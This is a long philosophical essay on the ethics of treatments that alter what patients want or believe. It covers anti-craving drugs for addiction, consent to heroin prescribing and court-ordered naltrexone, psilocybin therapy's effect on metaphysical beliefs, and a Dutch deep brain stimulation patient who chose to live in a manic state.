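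On Frankfurt's theory, consent also affects whether the treatment restores an addict's will, as well as whether a doctor may provide it. Scanlon notes that the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, because he would have taken it anyway, and it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Now suppose a court orders an implant for an unwilling addict, and it works so well that he would abstain whatever he wanted. He is glad to abstain, but it is again a coincidence that he does what he wants. If he had asked for the implant himself, his wish to abstain would explain why he abstains.

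### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. If a man wants a drink and also wishes he didn't, the wish is one more desire in the conflict, and Frankfurt needs to explain why it should count for more than the desire to drink.

Watson instead distinguishes what someone wants from what he values, meaning what he would judge to be part of a good life when he is calm and honest with himself. Frankfurt and Watson can disagree about the same patient. A man might want to be rid of his taste for wine because his in-laws disapprove, even though he calmly judges that wine does his life no harm. Frankfurt would have to count him as an unwilling drinker, while Watson could say that a drug to stop him wanting wine would serve his in-laws' values rather than his own.

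Watson's account works best for someone who gives in to a craving while still judging that he shouldn't. Neil Levy thinks addiction often changes the judgement too. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* calls this a judgment-shift account, which Levy models on the disturbance of the dopamine system in drug addiction. On this account, a drinker with a bottle in front of him concludes that tonight is an exception, then changes his mind again the next morning.

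Levy's *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) describes addiction as a failure to extend one's will over time. An addict can decide what to do now but can't rely on himself to carry out the decision next week. In *Autonomy, responsibility and the oscillation of preference*, Levy accepts that addicts respond to fairly ordinary incentives and that their behaviour is voluntary, but he denies that this makes them fully responsible or shows that addiction isn't a disease.

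### How a preference reverses

Martin, an invented roofer, drinks. If he drinks tonight, he will miss a day out with his daughter in three days' time. He would value the drink at 50 and the day out at 100 if he could have either at once. A standard formula for how people discount delayed rewards is

value = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days and k is how steeply the person discounts. Let k be 1 per day. Tonight the drink is worth 50/(1 + 0) = 50 and the day out is worth 100/(1 + 3) = 25, so Martin drinks. Ten days ago the drink was ten days away and the day out thirteen. They were worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and 100/14, or about 7.1, so he firmly intended to stay sober. His preference reversed two days before the drink, when both were worth about 16.7. He had learned nothing new.

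This is hyperbolic discounting. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, contrasts it with the exponential formula that banks use for interest. Under that formula, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so Martin would still prefer on the night whichever reward he preferred ten days ahead.

An anti-craving drug that cut the drink's value from 50 to 20 would end the reversal, because even on the night he would value the day out more, at 25. If a drug dulled all his pleasures by the same proportion, he would still drink, because the drink would be worth 20 to him and the day out only 10.

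It is unclear which evaluation is Martin's own. He was calmer ten days ago, but the rewards were then so far off that he cared little about either. Letting an earlier decision rule a later one also seems odd. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss the worry that someone who merely abides by this morning's decision is taking orders from an earlier self.

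*Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* suggests avoiding this problem by treating the self as a team of momentary agents. Martin can ask what he should do as a person who exists over time, as well as what he should do now. From that standpoint no day counts more than another, and 100 is more than 50. This is a better reason to favour sobriety than the earlier Martin's calmness. But a long view isn't always authentic. A woman with anorexia can calmly plan a month of starvation and carry it out. If Martin's plan is more authentic than his craving, that is because it also fits what he has valued for years, including his daughter.

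### Naltrexone and deep brain stimulation

Naltrexone tablets require a new decision every day, and a patient can skip one when he wants heroin to work. The extended-release form is an injection that lasts about a month, so he can choose it on a good day and stay protected on the bad ones. (A self-binding directive, discussed later, does something similar with a document.)

Krupitsky, Nunes and colleagues (2011) tested the injection in Russia, where doctors may not prescribe methadone or buprenorphine for addiction. In *Injectable extended-release naltrexone for opioid dependence*, they randomly assigned 250 patients who had been through detoxification to naltrexone or a placebo for 24 weeks. The median patient on naltrexone had confirmed abstinence in 90 per cent of weeks, compared with 35 per cent on placebo. Craving fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in the naltrexone group and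 hardly changed in the placebo group.

*Extended-Release Naltrexone to Prevent Opioid Relapse in Criminal Justice Offenders* (Lee, Friedmann and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 308 Americans who were on probation or parole or had recently been in trouble with the law. Over 24 weeks, 43 per cent of those assigned to naltrexone relapsed, compared with 64 per cent of those who received counselling and referral to other treatment. Over 78 weeks, there were no overdoses in the naltrexone group and seven in the counselling group.

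By then, about a year after the injections ended, the two groups had the same proportion of opioid-free urine tests. The drug seems to have supported the participants' resolve while it was active, but not to have strengthened that resolve permanently. The trial was unblinded, and everyone in it had already said they wanted treatment without opioids. In Frankfurt's terms they were mostly unwilling addicts, so we can infer little from the results about people who accept naltrexone only to satisfy a judge.

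The evidence for DBS is much more limited. In *Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens in treatment-resistant alcohol use disorder*, Bach, Luderer and colleagues (2023) compared real and sham stimulation in 12 patients over six months. Stimulation did not significantly delay the first relapse, the trial's main outcome. Patients receiving it had more abstinent days, less craving and less anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure). With so few patients, these secondary results do little more than justify a larger trial.

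### Weight-loss drugs and alcohol

The newest candidates for anti-craving treatment are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Doctors began to study them for addiction after patients taking them for other reasons reported less interest in drinking. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares four placebo-controlled trials.

| Drug | Participants | Length | Drinking | Craving |
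|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, 2022 | 127 seeking treatment | 26 weeks | No overall effect on heavy drinking days | Weaker brain response to pictures and other cues of alcohol |
| Semaglutide injection, 2025 | 48 not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | Fewer drinks per drinking day, but no fewer drinking days | Lower |
| Semaglutide injection, 2026 | 108 seeking treatment, all with obesity | 26 weeks | Fewer heavy drinking days | Lower |
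| Semaglutide tablets, 2026 | 50 seeking treatment, all overweight or obese | 8 weeks | Fewer drinks per drinking day | Lower in daily life, unchanged in the laboratory |

Only 58 of the exenatide patients completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. In the trial of semaglutide tablets, participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving. This rating was the trial's main test, and *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that it was no lower on semaglutide than on placebo.

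The largest effect comes from a Danish trial, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026), which also offered all participants cognitive behavioural therapy. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, a difference of 13.7 after adjustment for baseline. Craving scores fell by 9.2 and 6.1 points respectively on a 30-point scale.

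A blood marker of alcohol fell by about half with semaglutide, which supports the result. The marker did not fall with placebo, although those participants reported drinking nearly half as much as before, so some of them probably drank more than they reported.

Klausen and colleagues tried to keep participants from knowing which treatment they received by having them wear blindfolds, and headphones to mask the click of the injection pen. But 57 per cent of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7 per cent of the placebo group, and many could have guessed what they were getting. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports that doctors would need to treat 4.3 patients with semaglutide for one to benefit, compared with 7 or more with approved drugs. The confidence interval for the semaglutide figure runs from about 2 to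 30, so it is too early to call semaglutide better.

A man who drinks less on semaglutide because alcohol now makes him sick may still want to drink as much as ever, which would leave his conflict as bad as before. The lower craving scores suggest that the drug does more than cause nausea, but Singh and Das consider the explanation unsettled. No trial has yet shown that people stay sober for long or that the benefit continues after they stop taking the drug.

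### Do these drugs blunt other desires?

Semaglutide may reduce several kinds of wanting at once. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), smokers on the drug cut down on cigarettes more than smokers on placebo. epocrates reports that cannabis use fell in the tablet trial, though only 11 participants used it. But Klausen and colleagues found no clear effect on smoking among their 31 smokers.

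A smoker may be pleased to lose another bad habit along with smoking, but he would not want to lose his interest in music or his children. Bennett (2026), in *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing*, reports that some users feel flat or joyless. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* describes three patients on a related drug who lost motivation and interest. One had "the mehs" and felt she was "moving through life on an assembly line". Losing weight had let her be more active with her children, but she didn't enjoy it. She improved after her doctor lowered the dose and added an antidepressant, so it isn't clear which change helped.

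Larger studies are more reassuring. In the Danish trial, ratings of psychological health improved more on semaglutide than on placebo. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality* reviewed trials in which depression scores were similar to or better than those on placebo. As with DBS, though, a few people can be badly affected even when the average result is good. Experts quoted in Newsbeast's *Μύθοι και αλήθειες για τα φάρμακα GLP-1* see no evidence that the drugs change lasting traits such as extraversion, and think it more likely that they make rewards less compelling.

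General blunting is a plausible side effect in some patients, though nobody yet knows how many. A doctor can at least ask about it. If Martin drinks less but no longer looks forward to Saturdays, the drug has not restored the life he wanted to stop drinking for.

### Can addicted people consent to their own drug?

Some clinics prescribe heroin to people when other treatments have failed. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the Canadian philosopher Louis Charland questioned whether such patients are competent to consent. They can understand the facts, but he thought competence also requires being accountable for the values behind one's choice. If addiction has reshaped a person's values around heroin and compels them to seek it, they can hardly refuse free heroin, so their agreement isn't real consent.

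Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and autonomy* (2006) that people who come to a clinic to enrol are usually sober enough to think clearly. They argue that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if nobody could resist it, and that some people can resist heroin. They treat the desire for heroin as a strong but ordinary appetite, like hunger or lust, which doesn't invalidate consent. In *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), which discusses their later work, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar says they also claim that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his addictive desire.

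Some historical evidence suggests that many people can stop using heroin when their circumstances change. In the 1970s the American sociologist Lee Robins followed soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, and only about 12 per cent became addicted again in the three years after they came home. But these soldiers had left the war and their suppliers behind, so they had an easier task than a man deciding whether to accept a daily supply from a nurse.

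Foddy and Savulescu set too strict a test by requiring an irresistible force. A gambler whose judgement shifts whenever he passes a casino could resist, yet we would hesitate to let him sign away his house there. Charland's argument would disqualify almost everyone whom heroin prescribing is meant to help, without assessing them individually. Martin's arithmetic suggests a compromise. Clinicians could ask for the patient's consent when he is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, delay the first dose by a week or two, and then ask again. If he agrees both times and can explain why he prefers prescribed heroin to methadone, his craving is a poor reason to dismiss his consent.

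Consent to naltrexone doesn't raise Charland's worry in the same way, because the patient is choosing against his craving, although someone else may be pressuring him to consent.

### Treatment as the price of release

Suppose a judge offers to release a heroin user from prison if he accepts a monthly naltrexone injection. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave someone worse off than he has a right to be. If the sentence is lawful and fair, a prisoner who refuses serves the sentence he already had, so the offer gives him another option without making him worse off. An unwilling addict might welcome both the release and the injection.

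The bioethicist Arthur Caplan went further in *Denying autonomy in order to create it* (2008). He argued that even compulsory naltrexone could be justified for a limited time, because a person whom addiction compels has little autonomy to violate, and the drug could restore it. This assumes that the patient resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Applied to a willing addict, the same injection would be replacing his will, and a court has no reliable way to tell the two apart when both have every reason to say they want to stop. (Forced medication for psychosis raises further questions, discussed later.)

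Joel Feinberg thought offers can be coercive. In his example, a millionaire offers a woman a deal: if she sleeps with him, he will pay for the operation that would save her child. She can refuse and be no worse off than before, but he is using her desperation to control her. Critics of court-ordered treatment can make a similar complaint about a judge who uses a prisoner's fear of prison to get him to take a drug.

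The comparison is imperfect, since the judge may want to help and the prisoner has usually committed a crime. But Wertheimer's defence holds only if the court would have imposed the same sentence without the offer. Once naltrexone becomes routine, judges may start imposing longer sentences to make the offer more persuasive, and a man who refuses will then be punished for refusing.

Lee, Nunes and colleagues (2018) compared injected naltrexone with buprenorphine in 570 American adults. More than a quarter of those assigned to naltrexone never started it, because they had to detoxify first, compared with 6 per cent for buprenorphine. Among those who started, relapse rates were similar, at 52 per cent for naltrexone and 56 per cent for buprenorphine. A court therefore has little medical reason to insist on naltrexone for everyone. If it let a prisoner and his doctor choose among the effective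 drugs, he would have more say in his treatment, and the judge would have less reason to care whether he still felt a craving.

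## May a treatment change what a patient believes about reality?

Drugs for craving and low mood change what patients want or how they feel. Psychedelic therapy sometimes also seems to change what they believe about God, death or the nature of the mind, although doctors don't give it for that purpose.

Ruth, an invented patient, is a retired chemistry teacher with advanced cancer and severe depression. She has been an atheist since she was fifteen. After a dose of psilocybin, her depression lifts and she becomes certain that her consciousness will outlast her body. She is grateful for this. Her daughter thinks the hospital has used a drug to convert her mother.

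### What happens in psychedelic therapy

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical dosing session from a London trial with healthy volunteers. The volunteers attended a group preparation session and took their capsules the next day, each with a chaperone who stayed throughout. After five or six hours, staff checked that they were safe and talked with them about the experience. The volunteers went home six to eight hours after taking the drug. Patients also receive psychological support from trained therapists.

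The body converts psilocybin into psilocin, which activates serotonin 2A receptors. Nobody knows exactly how this relieves depression. Blaise (2026) notes in *These aren’t the beliefs you’re looking for* that the intensity and quality of the experience have repeatedly mattered more to patients' improvement than the dose, and that in many explanations disrupted beliefs help cause that improvement.

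One such explanation is the REBUS model ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). According to this model, people interpret experience through firmly held assumptions, and the drug loosens these enough for a patient to revise them. *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* reports that healthy volunteers became less confident in negative beliefs about themselves after 25 mg of psilocybin. Those whose confidence in these beliefs fell most tended to gain most in well-being four weeks later.

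If the model is right, the treatment works partly by changing the patient's outlook. But Ruth may believe both that she is a burden to her family and that death is the end. Doctors treating depression have good reason to weaken the first belief but no obvious reason to change the second.

### The legal position in late 2026

As of November 2026, psilocybin is still a Schedule I drug in the United States. *FDA moves to fast-track review of psilocybin and methylone for mental health* (Howard, 2026) describes this as the strictest category, for substances that the government considers to have no accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse. The FDA has not approved any classic psychedelics, which include psilocybin and LSD. In 2024 it declined to approve therapy with MDMA, a related drug, for post-traumatic stress disorder. According to *FDA Fast-Tracks Psychedelic Therapies for Depression,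 PTSD, and Alcohol Use Disorder* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the agency was concerned about the studies' design, patients' ability to tell which treatment they had received, and how long the benefit lasted.

In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to prioritize promising psychedelics, and the agency awarded vouchers for faster review to three developers. One of them, Compass Pathways, announced on 9 November that it had applied for approval of psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression (Reisman 2026, *Compass Submits Psilocybin Depression Drug To FDA*). In its two late-stage trials, psilocybin reduced depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo and 3.8 points more than a 1 mg dose, on a 60-point scale. The company also reported benefits lasting at least 26 weeks (BioSpace, *Compass’ Psychedelic Shows Durability ‘In Spades’ as Path to FDA Clears*).

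The timetable is uncertain. *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, in Psychiatric Times, says the FDA has reportedly shelved the voucher scheme, though a government spokesperson said it was continuing. Without the voucher, a review would normally take 10 to 12 months. If the FDA approves the drug, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states must still reschedule it before Compass can sell it. In Australia, authorised psychiatrists have been able to prescribe psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression since July 2023.

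### Do psychedelics change metaphysical beliefs?

Metaphysical beliefs concern the basic nature of reality. Physicalists (also called materialists) think everything is physical, including the mind. Dualists think mind and matter are separate, idealists think matter derives from mind, and panpsychists think mind is a basic feature of everything.

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who already planned to take a psychedelic at a ceremony or other guided session. Of the 866 who answered questions about their beliefs, the comparison over time included 122. They moved away from physicalism, with an effect size (d) of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effects were larger, at 0.53 and 0.73, among the 53 people taking a psychedelic for the first time.

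Timmermann and colleagues then looked for the same shift in a trial of 59 people with depression. Thirty received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, and 29 took the SSRI escitalopram for six weeks. The psilocybin group moved away from physicalism (d = 0.45), while the change in the escitalopram group was smaller and not significant (d = 0.2). The difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041), which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, so the trial offers weak support for the survey's finding.

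A later, larger study found almost no such shift. In *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (2024), Nayak, White and colleagues followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Before the experience, 24.4 per cent called themselves non-believers and 46.1 per cent believers. Two to three months afterwards, the figures were 25.4 and 46.6 per cent. Agreement with materialism, dualism and idealism did not change significantly either.

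One kind of belief did change. The 255 people who answered questions about other minds became more inclined to attribute consciousness to animals, plants and fungi. Their average rating for insects rose from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. This is a narrower change than Ruth's, because a person can decide that ants have experiences without giving up physicalism.

An earlier survey led by Nayak shows how self-selection can exaggerate conversion. The share of non-believers appeared to fall from 36 to 13 per cent, but the researchers had advertised the survey as being about belief change, which probably attracted people whose beliefs had changed. Respondents also had to recall their earlier beliefs. The advertisement for Nayak and colleagues' newer study did not mention beliefs, and participants first answered before taking the drug. Their initial ratings of consciousness in other beings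 were higher than the earlier respondents' recalled ratings, so some of the earlier respondents may have exaggerated their past scepticism.

The newer study could also have missed real changes. Most participants had taken psychedelics before, and on average they already disagreed with materialism, so some may have changed their minds years earlier. Belief in materialism appeared to fall among first-time users, though this analysis was exploratory. Only 2 to 4 per cent took the drug in a ceremony, whereas Timmermann and colleagues had recruited people for ceremonies and other guided sessions. Both surveys lost most of their original respondents, and neither had a comparison group that took no drug.

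Large changes in metaphysical belief are therefore probably uncommon among experienced users in ordinary settings, but they may be more common among newcomers in a spiritual setting. Most patients would be newcomers treated in a clinic, a combination that researchers have hardly studied. Nayak and colleagues warn against using their results to weaken ethical safeguards.

### Do psychedelics change personality?

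The best-known early finding is that psilocybin increases openness, the trait associated with curiosity and imagination. In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a lasting increase in healthy volunteers and linked it to mystical experiences during the session.

Later results have been mixed. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* describes two small placebo-controlled trials of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. Openness rose in only one of them. In *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, first-time users became slightly more open and slightly less conscientious over a year than students who took no psychedelics. Both differences shrank when the researchers adjusted for other ways the groups differed, such as earlier substance use.

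Personality may also change in patients treated for depression. Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues (2018, *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*) gave psilocybin to 20 people with treatment-resistant depression. Three months later, their neuroticism had fallen and their extraversion had risen. The study had no control group, and relief from depression might explain some of these changes.

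In the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram, openness rose by similar amounts with both drugs, according to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*. Neuroticism fell more with psilocybin, but *Catalyst for change* reports that none of the differences in personality change between the treatments was significant. So psychedelics may not change personality more than an ordinary antidepressant.

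Placebo-controlled studies of healthy people have produced conflicting results. In *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?*, Jerotic (2025) describes a study by Godfrey and colleagues as having a robust placebo-controlled design. Participants' neuroticism fell and their agreeableness rose after a single dose of psilocybin. How meaningful they found the experience and how much they dreaded losing their sense of self affected the fall in neuroticism. Jerotic thinks such rapid change could leave people less time to adjust than they have with an SSRI.

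Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues didn't find these changes when they randomly assigned 89 healthy people to a placebo or 10 mg or 25 mg of psilocybin. None of five personality traits differed between the groups after 8 or 85 days. More than a third of the participants had taken psilocybin before, which might have hidden a change in openness, and the study was too small to rule out modest effects.

Yet the volunteers said their values had changed. After 85 days, those who had taken psilocybin reported greater self-acceptance, appreciation of life, sense of purpose, spirituality and concern for others than the placebo group. They did not report becoming more religious. The questionnaire relied on their own impression of how much they had changed since the session. When the researchers used other questionnaires to measure empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, they found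 no difference between the groups. Perhaps these questionnaires missed a real change, or perhaps the volunteers reported change because they expected to be different after an extraordinary day.

### Expectation and broken blinding

Expectancy is the effect of a person's own predictions on what she experiences or reports. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* describes an influential early psilocybin study whose volunteers all took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally. The researchers spent about eight hours preparing each volunteer and told them to expect greater awareness and insight. Some of this very likely affected what they reported.

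Placebos usually control for expectancy, but only if participants don't know what they have taken. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues used starch capsules as their placebo, and acknowledge that most people could probably tell them from psilocybin. A volunteer who sees the walls move knows she has had psilocybin and may expect to change, while one who feels nothing for six hours knows she hasn't and may be disappointed.

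Researchers can compare a high dose with a very low one, as Compass did in its second trial, though this only partly hides which dose each patient received. BioSpace's *Final psychedelics guidance suggests FDA is 'receptive' to helping companies succeed* reports that the FDA's final guidance for psychedelics developers, published in 2026, suggests additional blinding measures and tests of how long benefits last. Patients' expectations may not explain all of the benefit, since they did not significantly affect the results for psilocybin in the escitalopram trial. But that trial was small and would have missed a moderate influence.

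### Does the therapy comfort people with a false belief?

Suppose Ruth's old view was right and death is the end. Critics of psychedelic therapy worry that the treatment would then relieve her fear by giving her a false belief, which would be a strange way for a hospital to treat a patient.

The philosopher Chris Letheby answered this objection in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021). He argues that the benefit comes mainly from a change in how patients experience themselves. Someone who has thought of herself for years as a failure stops seeing herself that way for a few hours. She learns that her view of herself can change, and afterwards she is less convinced of it. She can learn this without believing anything supernatural. On Letheby's view, a new belief in an afterlife may accompany the benefit, but the benefit does not depend on it.

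Nayak and colleagues' data fit this view. In an earlier paper on participants from the same project, they reported lasting improvements in mental health, yet the participants' metaphysical beliefs hardly changed. Because there was no control group, we can't be sure psilocybin caused the improvements, but people evidently felt better without much change in those beliefs.

Other studies suggest that metaphysical belief sometimes contributes to well-being. In Timmermann and colleagues' survey, people who moved further from physicalism also gained more in well-being. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* reports that belief in idealism statistically accounted for part of the link between past psychedelic use and well-being. These are correlations, and feeling better might also make it easier to believe in a friendlier universe.

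Letheby doesn't dismiss the rival explanation, which he calls the Metaphysical Belief Theory. In *Psychedelics, atheism, and naturalism*, Letheby (2022) criticised another writer's arguments against it. According to *Embracing change*, he later argued that non-physicalist beliefs do explain why psychedelics reduce fear of death. That study compared long-term ayahuasca users with non-users, and its results contradicted this. The users' acceptance that nothing lasts explained their different attitudes to death, while their metaphysical beliefs did not. *Embracing change* also points out that his only direct evidence was a weak correlation with panpsychism in a survey of 155 people that also tested twelve other beliefs.

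Letheby's original reply is therefore fairly convincing for depression, where patients' beliefs about themselves matter most. It is less convincing for someone in Ruth's position, because a belief in life after death could reduce her fear of dying.

If it does, her doctors haven't lied to her, provided they made no claims about an afterlife, but they have given her a conviction without evidence for it. Psilocybin acts on her serotonin receptors whether or not consciousness survives death, so she could have had the same experience either way, and it gives her little reason to believe either. As a chemist, she might accept this argument and still feel certain. A doctor has no duty to argue a dying woman out of a comforting belief, but should not have promised her that the treatment would reveal the truth about death.

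### Can anyone consent to an experience that changes how they judge it?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that lead to experiences a person can't know in advance and that change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful, but they are judging it by the values they have as vampires.

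Usually a person can choose by estimating how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it. Ruth has difficulty with the value. Suppose relief from depression is worth 40 to her. By her present standards, coming to believe in an afterlife would cost her 60, since she prizes clear thinking. By the standards she would have afterwards, the belief would be worth another 30. If relief were certain and the chance of conversion were 80 per cent, the treatment's expected value would be

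- by her present standards, 0.8 × (40 − 60) + 0.2 × 40 = −8
- by her later standards, 0.8 × (40 + 30) + 0.2 × 40 = 64

She should refuse by one standard and accept by the other. But with a 10 per cent chance of conversion, the values would be 34 and 43, so she should accept by both. Evidence on how often beliefs change therefore helps us judge how serious Paul's problem is for a patient.

Paul would reply that Ruth can't know how much she would lose by the change until she has experienced it. Ruth can't know how it would feel, but she knows without taking psilocybin that she objects to believing things without evidence. People also validly consent to having children or emigrating without knowing what it will be like. Paul suggests that they can choose in order to discover who they will become. This reason suits an adventurous volunteer better than a depressed patient who mainly wants to sleep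 and enjoy her grandchildren's visits.

William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021) that the unusual effects of psilocybin call for enhanced consent, a fuller process than psychiatrists normally use for medication. They say the doctor should discuss possible changes in personality and worldview, and the chance of an overwhelming experience that is hard to put into words. They also suggest questions for starting that conversation.

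Timmermann and colleagues also think researchers and clinics may have a duty to mention belief change. Nayak and colleagues agree that patients should hear about it, but think fears of conversion may be exaggerated.

*Navigating groundlessness* examines "ontological shock", the distress that can follow when a psychedelic experience undermines someone's basic picture of reality. A patient considering psychedelic treatment needs to know that it could leave her less certain about reality than she was before.

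Enhanced consent can help Ruth consider in advance how she would regard a new conviction and whom she would want to talk to about it, though it can't show her what the experience will be like. Her later gratitude would be weak evidence that the change was right for her, for the same reason as with a patient whose values DBS has changed.

### Could a patient absorb the therapist's worldview?

Psychedelics can make people more suggestible while the drug is active. The review *Do psychedelics change beliefs?* argues that they may change how strongly feelings and other people's suggestions influence what someone believes, rather than create new beliefs from nothing. Ruth's certainty might then come partly from a therapist who talked about "the universe" while Ruth lay with her eyes closed.

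Timmermann and colleagues' survey offers some support. People who felt more emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony moved further from physicalism, and the strength of this link varied with how readily they conformed to their peers. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't record the views of those around each participant, so they can't tell whether beliefs passed from one person to another. Clinical staff could have influenced patients too. Nayak and colleagues found no effect of a ceremonial setting, but their sample included very few ceremonial users.

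Therapists influence patients without drugs as well. A cognitive therapist tries to change what a patient believes, and a patient may adopt her therapist's politics along with his advice. But an ordinary patient can argue back and think it over before the next appointment. During a psilocybin session she may be unable to argue at all, and the drug may be lowering her resistance. (Chatbots raise a related worry about moral beliefs, discussed later.)

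UCSF's *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* recommends that therapists practice epistemic humility, helping patients think about a changed belief without endorsing or rejecting it. The philosopher Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes instead thinks patients would benefit from learning some metaphysics. His paper *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* offers a "Metaphysics Matrix", a chart of the main positions, including physicalism and several kinds of panpsychism.

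The chart could help a patient who comes home bewildered and believes that she must choose between her old atheism and madness. But it could also steer a suggestible patient, who may take a list of options as a hint that she ought to choose one. Therapists could reduce this risk by keeping metaphysics out of the dosing session and discussing it some days later, if the patient raises it. When Ruth asks whether what she saw was real, the therapist can say that the session doesn't settle the question and ask what she makes of it.

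### Does belief change need its own standard of consent?

A stricter test of capacity would be a mistake. Ruth can understand that her beliefs might change, remember this, and weigh it against her depression. Requiring patients to also know what the change would be like would bar nearly everyone from the treatment, including people who have run out of alternatives.

A possible change in Ruth's view of death calls for a different discussion than a change in mood does. Someone who takes a treatment for depression has asked for her mood to change and can usually tell whether she likes the result. Ruth has not asked for a new view of death, and if she acquires one, she will use it to judge whether the treatment went well. A change in her belief that she is a burden needs less discussion, because she wants to be rid of that belief and ordinary therapy would also try to change it.

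The doctor should therefore tell her separately about possible changes in worldview, and the clinic should forbid staff to promote their own beliefs. The doctor should word the warning carefully, because telling suggestible patients that psilocybin often reveals a conscious universe may lead more of them to believe in one. It would be more accurate to say that some people come away with new convictions about God, death or the mind, that others don't, that nobody yet knows how often this happens to patients, and that having such a conviction after taking a drug doesn't make it true.

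## Should doctors honour a choice to live in a manic state?

A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease had a harder choice than Ruth. She could not know how psilocybin would change her, but he had already lived both with and without DBS. Without it he could think clearly but couldn't get out of bed, and he chose stimulation, which let him move but made him manic.

### The Dutch case

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues described the man in *Manipulation of mental competence* (*Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Geneeskunde*, 2004). He was 62 and had received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself, ran up serious debts and lost decision-making capacity. A mood stabiliser did not relieve his mania.

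When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. The doctors found no setting that avoided both the mania and the severe movement symptoms. He could live either in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday tasks.

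After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors let him decide with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have the stimulation turned back on and to live on a psychiatric ward, so he entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal committal.

Some later versions of the story differ from the original. Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, suggests that new settings might resolve the mania, although the doctors had already looked for a workable setting and found none. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, call the man disinhibited rather than manic, add that the range of tolerable settings had narrowed as his disease progressed, and leave out the committal. The man had to give up his freedom to keep the stimulation, but a reader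 of this version might picture him as talkative and living at home.

### The argument for honouring his choice

The argument for what the doctors did has four premises:

1. The man had capacity only with the stimulation off, so the choice he made then has authority over what he says while manic.
2. A competent person may choose a future in which he will lack capacity.
3. Being bedridden did not distort his choice.
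4. He had no better treatment option, and nobody else had a strong enough claim to stop him.

If all four are true, the doctors should restore the stimulation and look after him on the ward.

The report's Dutch title calls the man's capacity "manipuleerbaar", or manipulable. His doctors could remove or restore it by changing the stimulator's settings, so they also decided which state to consult him in. They needed a better reason for choosing a state than liking the answer he gave in it.

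*A manic episode after bilateral subthalamic stimulation* (Claeys, Santens and colleagues, 2013) describes a 68-year-old man in Ghent who climbed onto the roof and planned to build a swimming pool on top of his flat. He felt fantastic and had no insight into the change in his behaviour. Someone in that condition can't weigh the harms of mania, because he doesn't believe there are any. The Dutch patient, with his stimulation off, could consider both his debts and his immobility. This is a good reason to let him decide in that state, but it doesn't show that he was more truly himself when bedridden.

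Patients choose to lose capacity whenever they agree to a general anaesthetic, but a manic patient, unlike an anaesthetised one, can still make plans and try to leave. By choosing the ward, the Dutch patient also accepted that staff might keep him there when he objected.

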